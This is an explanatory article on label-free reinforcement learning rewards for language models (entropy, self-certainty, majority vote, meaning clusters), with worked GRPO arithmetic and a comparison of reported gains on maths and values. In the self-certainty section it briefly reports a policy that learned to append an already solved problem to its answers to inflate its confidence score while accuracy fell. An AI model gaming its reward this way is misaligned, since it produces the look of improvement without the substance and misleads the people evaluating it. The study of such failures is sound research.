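# Why unsupervised reward signals help language models with reasoning but not with values

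## What is an unsupervised reward, and what counts as reasoning or as values?

An unsupervised reward (or label-free reward) is a score that a training program computes for a language model's output without using human labels or known answers. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and then does more of whatever scored well, so every attempt needs a score. Usually the score comes from people judging which of two responses is better, or from checking an answer against an answer key. Both methods cost money, and neither helps much with problems that people cannot solve or grade themselves. Since 2025, several research groups have tried computing the score from the model itself, using its confidence, how often its own attempts agree, or the geometry of its internal states. These rewards have improved results in mathematics and coding, at least for a while, but the first reported test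 on the values of individual people found no gain.

### The model as a policy

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To generate a response, we sample a token, append it to the text and repeat. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the full response, so the language model is the policy. Training it changes how likely it is to produce different responses, raising the probability of some and lowering that of others.

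In pretraining, the first stage of training, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters over trillions of tokens of text to make each actual next token more probable. The resulting base model continues text, and has not been trained specifically to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with governors, gambling law and calendar trivia, the sort of text that surrounds such a sentence on the web. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through further training, named Bush, added the dates of his two terms and stopped.

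Tülu 3 is an instruct model, which is a base model trained further to follow instructions, usually with the help of human preference data (records of which of two or more responses people judged better). If a label-free training run starts from an instruct model, people's judgements have already shaped that model, so "no human labels" describes only the last stage of its training.

### One round of training

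*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the usual algorithm in this field. One round of GRPO works as follows.

Take a single prompt, say a competition problem. The policy produces a group of responses to it. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, but eight will do for illustration. Each response then gets a score. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two of the eight are right. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the scores, is 0.43. GRPO turns each score into an "advantage":

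advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Each right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the responses with positive advantages and lowers it in the others, in proportion to the advantage. All the tokens of a response share one advantage, so a pointless digression inside a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. GRPO uses the group's average reward as its estimate of the expected reward, whereas PPO, an older algorithm, used a second network about the size of the policy to make that estimate.

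Since only relative scores count, a group of answers with identical scores contributes nothing to the model's update. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes this for groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. The same is true of label-free scores. If all eight samples agree, a reward for agreement gives them all the same score.

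GRPO discourages large changes to the policy in two ways. The first is a clip, which stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction within an update cycle. The second is a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. GRPO computes the divergence between the current policy and a frozen reference model, normally the policy as it was before reinforcement learning, and subtracts the result, times a coefficient, from the quantity that training maximises. *DeepSeekMath* set the coefficient at 0.04.

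The penalty barely slows a single step. Suppose training has doubled a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.8. By the update formula that Wang and colleagues derive, the penalty pulls the token back with a weight of 0.04 × (0.4/0.8 − 1) = −0.02. If the token is in one of the two right responses above, the reward pushes it up with a weight of +1.73. The penalty matters mainly over many rounds, or when the scores in a group cancel out and nothing else is acting on the policy. Many teams training reasoning models have dropped it. Lambert explains that their runs had grown longer and their rewards had become harder to over-optimise, meaning harder to raise without real improvement. That second reason depends on having an answer key or a test suite behind the score, so it may not hold when the model scores itself.

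### Where the score comes from

The GRPO procedure is the same wherever the scores come from. This made label-free rewards easy to try, because researchers only had to change the source of the scores.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores trace back to human preference data. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to assign each response a number that reproduces their choices. The standard recipe for fitting it is the Bradley–Terry model:

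P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If response A scores 1 point higher than the other response, a labeller has a 73% chance of picking it, and if the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. Only differences matter, so nobody has to rate a response on an absolute scale. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model and the template for most later work, used 33,000 prompts with comparisons to train the reward model and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. He estimates that collecting such data well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

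The other established source of reward is an answer key or a test. Tülu 3 (Lambert et al.) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a few lines of code extract the final number from the response and compare it with 77. If the prompt asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the checking code runs the function on inputs with known outputs and gives a reward of 1 when every test passes. Many different programs can pass, so a coding problem doesn't need a single right answer, but the check must give the same result whoever runs it.

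Preference labels lack that property. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they are not ground truth as labels in a mathematical dataset are, and that a labeller may favour a confident answer even when it is wrong. A preferred response is also only the better of two, and both may be bad.

Then there is the model itself. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, divide unsupervised rewards into two types. Intrinsic rewards use only the model's own probabilities, samples or hidden states. External ones find something outside the model to test against without anyone writing an answer, for example by asking the model to predict the next passage of an ordinary document or by exploiting problems whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. (Elsewhere in reinforcement learning "intrinsic reward" means a bonus for novelty,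 which pushes a policy towards unfamiliar territory. Confidence rewards tend to push the opposite way.)

Four families of intrinsic reward matter most for the contrast between reasoning and values:

- Entropy rewards favour responses during which the model's next-token probabilities were concentrated on a few options.
- Confidence rewards, of which self-certainty is the best known, measure how far those probabilities lie on average from a uniform distribution, in which every token would be equally likely.
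- A majority-vote reward gives 1 to each response whose final answer matches the most common answer among the model's samples, and 0 to the rest.
- Geometric rewards use the hidden states, the long lists of numbers that the model computes internally for each token, and one of them, stable rank, expresses how many directions those states spread over.

He and colleagues call the field unsupervised RLVR. They deliberately keep the word "verifiable" because they restrict the term to tasks that have a checkable answer, even though the training program never sees it. Their theory therefore concerns mathematics and similar problems, and anyone who applies it to values is extending it.

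### Entropy, pass@1 and pass@k

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If a model must choose between "yes" and "no", its entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when it gives each a probability of 50%. Entropy falls as the model becomes more confident, to 0.47 bits at 90% and 10%, 0.08 bits at 99% and 1%, and zero at complete certainty.

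The formula does not include which outcome is correct. A model with 90% on a correct "yes" and a model with 90% on an incorrect "yes" have the same entropy. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that, without further calibration, neither a response's probability nor the entropy of the model's predictions is a probability of being correct. Whether either one tracks correctness for a given model on a given set of problems is an empirical question, and most of what follows about reasoning depends on the answer.

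Progress on reasoning tasks is measured by pass@1, the chance that a single sampled response is right, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. For one problem with a success rate of p per sample, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem one time in five has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@8 of 83% on that problem.

Averaged over many problems, pass@1 and pass@16 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems and a model solves each of them 40% of the time. Its pass@1 is 40%, and with 16 tries it will almost certainly solve each problem at least once, so its pass@16 is close to 100%. If the model always solves the first problem after training but never solves the second, its pass@1 rises to 50% while its pass@16 falls to 50%. This is an improvement for a user who asks once, but pass@1 alone doesn't show that the model has lost the ability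 to solve the second problem.

### One right answer, and three kinds of values

Lambert notes that "value" means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning and a moral or ethical principle in discussions of alignment. Here, "values" has the second meaning, broadened slightly to include what people want from a response.

We can sort the targets by what a person needs to know to grade a response correctly. For a reasoning task, the prompt and the response are enough. They are usually enough for shared values too, which are standards that nearly everyone accepts, such as that an answer should be clear, address the question and not help anyone harm others. Groups of people disagree about contested values, so the grader also needs to know whose standard applies. Individual values are particular to one person, so the grader needs information about that person.

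A single request can involve all of these. Suppose someone asks how much they can drink and still drive home. The legal limit in their country is a fact. Almost everyone shares the view that the answer should state the limit plainly and should not encourage drunk driving. People disagree about how much an assistant should lecture an adult who asked for a number. Whether a blunt or a gentle warning works better depends on the person asking.

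Pooling everyone's judgements does not remove the last two kinds. If 60% of labellers prefer response A and 40% prefer B, a Bradley–Terry reward model fits a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, in favour of A, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards A for everybody. Any score that depends only on the prompt and the response, whether from labels or the model's own confidence, will fail to match the preferences of at least 40% of these people on this pair. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes how findings that judgements vary across people and contexts have led researchers towards reward models for particular groups or individuals.

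It can be hard to tell from the data which kind of value is at stake. Wang and colleagues report that when Anthropic collected comparisons for its early work on helpful and harmless assistants, its researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Presumably some of the mismatches came from carelessness or close calls, and others from real disagreement. Separating these causes takes more than one choice per pair, but it could be done with repeated judgements from people whose identities are recorded. Differences between groups would then suggest a contested value, while differences that persist for one person across many pairs would suggest an individual one.

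The border with reasoning is also unclear. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, split preference into a part that can be checked, a part that people can put into words and a part that shows up only in their choices. They find that the checkable part doesn't capture all of preference, even in domains that researchers usually treat as fully verifiable. Two correct proofs can differ in ways that mathematicians care about. Some label-free methods also need a clean final answer for samples to vote on, and He and colleagues point out that many general tasks offer no criterion for such a vote.

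Whether a model can improve using only its own signals depends on the kind of target. Where there is one right answer, it depends on whether the answers the model is most confident in tend to be right. For shared values such as clarity and harmlessness, which are common in pretraining text, it depends on how firmly the model already represents them. On a contested question, high confidence may reflect only which side the training data favoured. Individual values pose a more basic difficulty, because unless the prompt carries some information about the person, the model's probabilities, samples and hidden states will be the same whoever is asking.

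## How do entropy, confidence and majority-vote rewards work, and what do they gain on reasoning?

Entropy, confidence and majority-vote rewards all assume that a reasonably capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident. In the spring of 2025, at least six research groups tested this on mathematics, coding and science questions by training models with a measure of confidence in place of an answer key. Several reported gains close to those from training with real answers. The models were small and open, mostly Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The scores below are from 2025 and from models of that kind, unless a later date is given.

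### Entropy rewards

A response of T tokens comes with T entropies, H₁ to H_T, one for each next-token distribution. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, computed a reward from these distributions in two ways:

token-level reward = −(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T)

trajectory-level reward = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(y_T)

Here p(y₁) is the probability that the model gave to the token it actually sampled at step 1, and so on.

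Suppose the model gives one token a 90% probability and another 10% at some step. The token-level reward drops by 0.47 bits whichever token is sampled. The trajectory-level reward drops by 0.15 bits if the likely token is sampled and by 3.32 bits if the unlikely one is. On average, both rewards drop by the same amount (0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47), but they rank individual responses differently because the token-level reward penalises passing through uncertain steps, while the trajectory-level reward penalises making improbable choices at those steps. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the trajectory version suits short problems with a few acceptable solution routes, while the token version suits long chains of reasoning in which a model can go wrong partway through.

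They lowered entropy with three methods:

- **Fine-tuning (EM-FT).** The model writes one response to each prompt, and the optimiser changes the parameters directly to reduce the token-level entropy of that response. There is no reward and no comparison between responses.
- **Reinforcement learning (EM-RL).** The model writes four responses to each prompt, and one of the two entropy rewards takes the place of the answer key. The algorithm is RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response's score with the average of the others.
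- **Inference-time adjustment (EM-INF).** The parameters stay fixed. Before each token, 5 to 15 steps of gradient descent adjust the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens until their entropy reaches a floor. The top token always stays on top, so the method only makes a difference when the next token is sampled at random.

Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on 35,000 maths problems and Eurus-2-7B-SFT on 25,000 coding problems. For comparison, they ran GRPO and ordinary RLOO on the same prompts with answers or tests attached. On five maths tests, the token-level entropy reward raised the average from 24.9% to 42.9%, compared with 42.1% for GRPO and 43.9% for RLOO. On two coding tests, it raised the average from 22.3% to 27.0%, compared with 25.4% for GRPO and 27.5% for RLOO. Fine-tuning reached 40.2% in mathematics with about a thirteenth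 of the computation, but it raised the coding average only to 22.8%.

Although the reward used no labels in these runs, the coding model had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The researchers also used a validation set to decide when to stop each reinforcement learning run. If they scored that set against known answers, as is usual, then labels helped choose the final model. The stopping point matters because accuracy tends to fall when training on such rewards goes on too long.

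EM-INF had its best result on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, where it raised the share of full problems that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved from 4.6% to 10.7%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model of 2024, solved 9.2%. A simpler baseline, which lowers the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is) until entropy reaches a target, reached 7.6% with the same Qwen model. On the maths tests, the temperature method did better than EM-INF. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average from 40.5% to 43.3%, while EM-INF raised it to 42.0%.

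Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used the mean token entropy rather than the sum:

reward = −(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T) / T

This method, called RENT, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score over five benchmarks from 50.2% to 57.7%. Models were trained on each benchmark's questions without the answers, then tested on those same questions, except for GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, which had separate training and test questions.

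Two control experiments show how much of that gain came from the entropy signal. One rewarded only correct formatting, because a model can lose marks by putting a correct answer where the grading program does not check. The other assigned a reward of 0 or 1 at random. Both gave 52.8%, so about a third of the improvement needed no measure of confidence. Much of the rest came from AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from a US high-school competition, where RENT scored 27.0%, the format reward 15.6% and the untrained model 11.0%.

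Prabhudesai and colleagues also found that confidence in the last few tokens of a response, especially those of the final answer, correlated most strongly with accuracy, while confidence in early tokens showed little correlation. Averaging confidence over the whole response therefore mixes a useful signal with a lot of noise from uncertainty about wording.

In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail. They used mean token entropy as the loss and minimized it directly for ten steps. The model's average score on four maths tests rose from 31.3% to 56.0%. With a logic test and a coding test included, its average rose from 29.2% to 51.1%, which was higher than the averages of several models that other groups had trained on thousands of labelled problems.

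Choosing that problem required labels, however, because Gao and colleagues looked for prompts that the model answered correctly about half the time, and only an answer key can show that. The key gave a wind speed of 12.8 miles per hour, but the exact answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, so some of the apparent inconsistency may have been rounding. The results also depended on the random seed, which could change the average score by a factor of two under identical settings. For the comparison across models, they report peak performance.

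Qwen models may also have seen the test problems during pretraining, so raising their confidence could simply bring out memorised answers. A later conference version, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, addresses this with a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on strictly decontaminated data. Training on one prompt for about ten steps still substantially improved the model's mathematics, logic and coding, so memorised test answers can't fully explain the gains.

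### Self-certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used self-certainty, the average distance from a uniform distribution, as the reward. If V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, U the uniform distribution over them, and p_t the model's distribution at step t, then

self-certainty = average over steps of KL(U ‖ p_t), where KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) × the sum over all tokens j of log(V × p(j))

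Entropy can also be written as a distance from the uniform distribution, since KL(p ‖ U) = log V − H(p). This weights each token by its probability, so tokens that the model has practically ruled out contribute almost nothing. KL divergence is not symmetric, and self-certainty uses the opposite order, KL(U ‖ p), which gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight.

A four-token vocabulary shows how entropy and self-certainty differ. If a model gives its most likely token 97% and the other three 1% each, entropy is 0.24 bits and self-certainty is 3.0 bits. If the other three instead get 2.8%, 0.1% and 0.1%, entropy barely changes, at 0.21 bits, but self-certainty rises to 4.3 bits because two of the tokens have become much less likely. Real vocabularies have over a hundred thousand tokens, so self-certainty mostly reflects how close to zero the model puts the probabilities of tokens it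 would never choose.

Intuitor trains a model using GRPO with self-certainty as the reward. Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with the current policy. When they used a frozen copy of the original model instead, after about 100 updates the policy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answers, which raised self-certainty while accuracy fell.

Confidence rewards generally have a problem with response length. Every token has a probability of at most 1, so adding tokens can't raise the summed log probability, and the reward favors short responses. Dividing by length removes that bias, but then a model can raise the average by adding predictable text. Zhao and colleagues tried both versions. Responses got shorter with the summed reward and longer with the averaged one, and accuracy suffered in both cases. Self-certainty held up better in their runs than either version.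 It also held up better than token-level entropy, which led the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to repeat a single character whatever the prompt.

Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B were trained with self-certainty as the reward on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested on MATH-500, a separate set of 500. The 3B model went from 54.4% to 61.2%, slightly below the 63.6% it reached under GRPO with real answers. The 7B model went from 63.6% to 75.0%, the same score as under GRPO. The 3B model also improved on code, which was not in the training problems. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it rose from 9.3% to 15.3% with self-certainty but fell to 8.5% with GRPO.

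Zhao and colleagues attribute self-certainty's advantage over GRPO on coding to its reward covering the entire response, while an answer key covers only the result. Their further experiments cast doubt on this as a general explanation. The advantage depended on the weight of the KL penalty, and with no penalty the score was 8.1%, below the untrained model. At 7 billion parameters the advantage disappeared, and self-certainty scored 19.0% to GRPO's 20.0%.

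One of the tests, AlpacaEval, was closer to preference than to reasoning. It measures how often a judge, here the language model GPT-4.1, prefers a model's response to a reference response. After training with the confidence reward on only maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.5% to 12.8%, compared with 8.5% under GRPO. So a confidence reward can improve something like clarity or helpfulness, which nearly everyone values. But Qwen2.5-7B is a base model and had a lot to learn about answering requests at all. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already answer requests, gained much less, rising from 11.1% to 12.4%, and GRPO did better on it, at 13.6%.

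In October 2026, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* questioned whether raising mean self-certainty leads to lasting improvement. Its method sorts the token scores within each response and compares responses at matching ranks. The results count as votes that determine whether each response gets a reward of 0 or 1. The method does not need to extract a final answer.

### Majority-vote rewards

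A majority-vote reward ignores the token probabilities and looks only at where the responses end up. The best-known version is TTRL, short for test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced. For each question it works as follows:

1. The policy samples 64 responses.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each one.
3. The program counts the answers, and the most common one becomes the pseudo-label, a stand-in for the correct answer.
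4. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
5. GRPO updates the policy on 32 of the 64 responses.

Suppose the question is the sum of all primes below 20, and eight samples give 77, 77, 77, 77, 58, 58, 78 and 75. (Leaving out 19 gives 58, counting 1 as a prime gives 78, and leaving out 2 gives 75.) The pseudo-label is 77, the most common answer. The four responses that reached it have an advantage of +1, and the other four have −1. The training program doesn't have the correct answer, so it would have rewarded 58 in the same way if more samples had left out 19. Later methods, such as *TTVS* (2026), define their reward with the same vote.

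"Test-time" means that the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers, and is then scored on them. This procedure raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice postgraduate science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Training on one maths benchmark also raised scores on the others, so the model learned more than the answers to particular questions. When Zuo and colleagues trained the same model on MATH-500 with the true answers, its accuracy curve was only slightly higher than with majority votes.

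Part of this gain seems to come from finishing answers within the token limit rather than from better mathematics. The team trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 22.3% of the hardest, so it was probably failing for some reason other than difficulty. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, so many were presumably cut off before giving an answer. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and accuracy was 71.2%. On the hardest problems, where finishing in time isn't enough, accuracy reached 39.2%.

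Zuo and colleagues also asked how voting can help when the vote is usually wrong. On AIME 2024, the first votes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B picked the right answer for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched what an answer key would have given. Their explanation, which they call "lucky hit", is that the wrong answers were scattered. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the samples, so even when the pseudo-label was wrong, most wrong responses differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0.

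This explains the 92% better than it explains the learning. Imagine 64 responses of which 11 give the same wrong answer, 6 give the right one, and 47 give other wrong answers. The 11 win the vote. The 47 correctly get a reward of zero, so 73% of the rewards are correct. But under GRPO the 11 have an advantage of +2.2 and all the others, including the 6 right ones, have −0.46, so training makes only the most common wrong answer more likely. The gains on AIME must come from somewhere else, such as the problems where the vote was right, or habits that carry over from one problem to another.

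Training on majority votes can make a single response more accurate than the original vote, even though the votes come from the model itself. On 83 problems from the AMC, an easier competition than AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended with a single-sample accuracy more than 20 points above its initial 16-sample vote. Zuo and colleagues point out that the model votes again after each update, so the pseudo-labels improve along with it.

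### Voting on meaning

Exact matching works for a number, but two correct explanations of why bond prices fall when interest rates rise will hardly ever match word for word. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, replaced it with clusters of meaning. Their method, EMPO, puts two responses in the same cluster if each one's answer implies the other's. The reward for a response is the share of the group that falls in its cluster:

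reward = number of responses in the same cluster / number of responses in the group

If eight responses are grouped by meaning into clusters of five, two and one, EMPO rewards each response with its cluster's share of the eight, which is 0.625, 0.25 or 0.125. A majority vote would give 0 to every response outside the largest cluster. Rewarding large clusters more lowers the semantic entropy, which is entropy computed over clusters instead of tokens. EMPO skips questions where this entropy is very high, because the model is mostly guessing, and questions where it is very low, because there is little left to gain and a risk of overconfidence.

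For maths problems, EMPO uses simple text patterns to compare answers. For other subjects, it uses a separate language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to judge whether two answers are equivalent. EMPO never gives this model a reference answer during training, but the model brings in knowledge from outside the policy, so in that respect EMPO is not purely intrinsic.

The training and test questions were different, which makes the evidence cleaner than TTRL's. Training on 20,000 maths problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five tests from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO with real answers. Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 18,000 questions from physics, economics and other subjects. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 32.1% to 50.1%, while GRPO reached 54.5%.

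The exam result looks less impressive next to another baseline, the untrained model with five worked examples in the prompt, which scored 46.8%. Compared with that, EMPO gained 6.7 points in science and engineering, gained nothing in the social sciences, and lost 1.7 points in the humanities. With a model twice the size, EMPO beat this baseline in every subject group, again by the widest margin in science and engineering. GRPO showed a similar pattern, so the subjects or the mix of training questions may matter more than the absence of labels.

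### Refinements since late 2025

Most later work keeps the vote and tries to make it more reliable. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) introduced SCOPE, which weights each vote by the model's confidence in the reasoning steps behind it, so an answer with two confident votes can beat one with three less confident votes. SCOPE also divides the responses into subgroups and estimates a separate pseudo-label for each, so that training does not reinforce only one answer. Qwen3-8B, a newer model, averaged 62.2% over four maths tests after training with SCOPE, compared with 58.2% with TTRL, 52.1% with Intuitor and 47.6% before training.

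*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority vote reduces dozens of responses to a single answer and discards the rest of the distribution, including correct minority answers. It estimates rewards from the whole distribution. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a pseudo-label only when agreement is strong, and adds negative labels that rule out unpromising answers. Among the variants that He and colleagues list, Co-Reward also counts votes from the model's answers to a rephrased version of the question, and R-Zero has a second model write new questions on which the first is about 50% confident.

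*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. One is sampling variation, since a vote over few responses may miss the answer that the model gives most often. The other is bias in the model itself, when its most common answer is wrong.

Taking more samples reduces sampling variation but doesn't correct a bias toward a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. A vote among 9 samples picks the less common answer 27% of the time, and a vote among 65 picks it about 5% of the time. The larger vote helps if the more common answer is right, but raises the chance of reinforcing a mistake from 73% to 95% if that answer is wrong. According to the 2026 analysis, this bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision. The method it proposes addresses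 only the effects of sampling variation, by making more cautious updates on questions where the vote is unreliable. That method matched or beat the best earlier voting method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the bias. It describes how rewarding a popular wrong answer increases its share of the votes in every round, and it adds verification with a tool so that the answer with the most votes can still lose. This external check may well be the right remedy, but it means the model no longer learns from its own signals alone.

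### How large are the gains?

The table shows the best-documented result for each signal. Scores are percentages, and figures in brackets are from comparison runs in the same study.

| Signal | Score for one response | Best-documented gain | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level entropy (Agarwal and colleagues) | −(H₁ + … + H_T) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five maths tests: 24.9 → 42.9 (GRPO 42.1, RLOO 43.9) | Next-token probabilities |
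| Trajectory-level entropy (Agarwal and colleagues) | log probability of the response | Eurus-2-7B-SFT, two coding tests: 22.3 → 26.4 (GRPO 25.4, RLOO 27.5) | Probabilities of the sampled tokens |
| Mean entropy (Prabhudesai and colleagues) | −(H₁ + … + H_T) / T | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, five tests: 50.2 → 57.7 (format reward 52.8) | Next-token probabilities |
| Mean entropy on one prompt (Gao and colleagues) | The same quantity, used as a loss | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, four maths tests: 31.3 → 56.0 | A prompt chosen with the help of known answers |
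| Self-certainty (Zhao and colleagues) | Mean of KL(U ‖ p_t) | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500: 63.6 → 75.0 (GRPO 75.0) | Next-token probabilities and a well-chosen KL penalty |
| Majority vote (Zuo and colleagues) | 1 if the answer is the most common one, otherwise 0 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024: 12.9 → 40.2, trained on the test questions | A final answer that a program can extract |
| Meaning clusters (Zhang and colleagues) | Share of the group in the same cluster | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five maths tests: 30.7 → 48.1 (GRPO 46.8) | A way to tell whether two answers mean the same |

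The gains in different rows are not comparable, because the groups report different starting scores for the same model. Four of them trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH problems. Before training, it scored 43.8% for Agarwal and colleagues, 46.7% for Zuo and colleagues, 53.0% for Gao and colleagues and 64.8% for Zhang and colleagues. Differences in prompts, sampling settings and length limits presumably explain most of this variation, and Zhang and colleagues mention that adding a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the question) improved the untrained model. The scores after training are closer together, between 70.8% and 83.4%. Zhang and colleagues, who had the highest starting score, reported the smallest gain, 13 points, while the others reported 26 to 37. A better prompt could therefore have produced a good part of the larger gains.

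The comparisons with GRPO are more reliable, since both runs in each pair start from the same model and use the same questions. On mathematics, label-free rewards usually come within two or three points of training with answers. Studies that compare label-free signals with each other disagree on which is best. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that RENT scored highest, at 57.7%, followed by majority voting at 55.9% and self-certainty at 55.5%, but RENT and voting are level when the 30 AIME problems are excluded. In the SCOPE experiments, voting beat self-certainty by about 6 points on Qwen3-8B.

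Entropy rewards help Llama models much less. When Agarwal and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same maths training, the token-level reward raised its five-test average from 19.6% to 19.9%, while RLOO with real answers reached 25.6%. Training on Gao and colleagues' single prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B from 23.6% to 24.3%. Majority voting did better, raising the instruct model from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500, though it had again trained on the test questions. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that Llama initially lacks some of Qwen's reasoning behaviours, which would make its confidence a poor guide to correctness. They give a similar reason for finding no gain in their test on individual values.

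## Why does rewarding confidence or agreement make answers more accurate?

None of the rewards described so far contains information about which answer is right, yet training on them often raised mathematics scores by ten points or more. The usual explanation, called sharpening, is that training moves probability towards answers the model already favoured, and on these tests those answers were right often enough for the average score to rise. For majority voting, a few lines of algebra show how this happens and when training will do harm.

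### What a majority vote does to the probabilities

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ old policy)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, in which each response y keeps its old probability times a factor that depends on its reward r(y):

new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

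Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, so the factor is e^(1/β) for responses that end in the most common answer and 1 for all the others. If the responses with the most common answer have a total probability of p, then

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In terms of odds, p / (1 − p), each step simply multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β).

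He et al. apply this rule repeatedly, starting each round from the previous round's policy. Suppose that β = 1, so the factor is e (about 2.72), and that every round reaches the exact solution. On problem A, the model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On problem B, it gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time, and various other answers the remaining 25%.

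| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A: right answer (most common) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Problem B: wrong answer (most common) | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Problem B: right answer | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Problem B: all other answers | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Average accuracy over both problems | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Average accuracy goes up even though the model almost stops solving problem B. The update reduces the probability of the right answer to B by the same proportion as the other less common answers. If the model's opinion were divided, the same update would push it towards the more common view.

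He and colleagues prove that the process continues until the most common answer has all the probability. Their theorem assumes a stable majority, meaning that the answer that wins the first vote also wins every later one, and effective learning, meaning that every update raises the winning answer's probability. (The proof needs a slightly stronger condition, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the exact solution.) The probability left on other answers then shrinks geometrically. If every update reaches the exact solution, that probability is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, or about 0.37 for β = 1. If each update covers only a tenth of the distance, the factor is about 0.94. In the limit, the model still reaches the winning answer by all its original routes in their original proportions, because the reward treats those routes alike.

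This result depends on each round starting from the latest policy. GRPO usually penalizes distance from a frozen copy of the original model instead, and with β = 1 problem A would then stop at 0.80. In practice β is much smaller, so the penalty does little to prevent near-certainty. *DeepSeekMath* uses β = 0.04, which makes e^(1/β) about 72 billion, so the exact solution gives almost any winning answer a probability close to 1.

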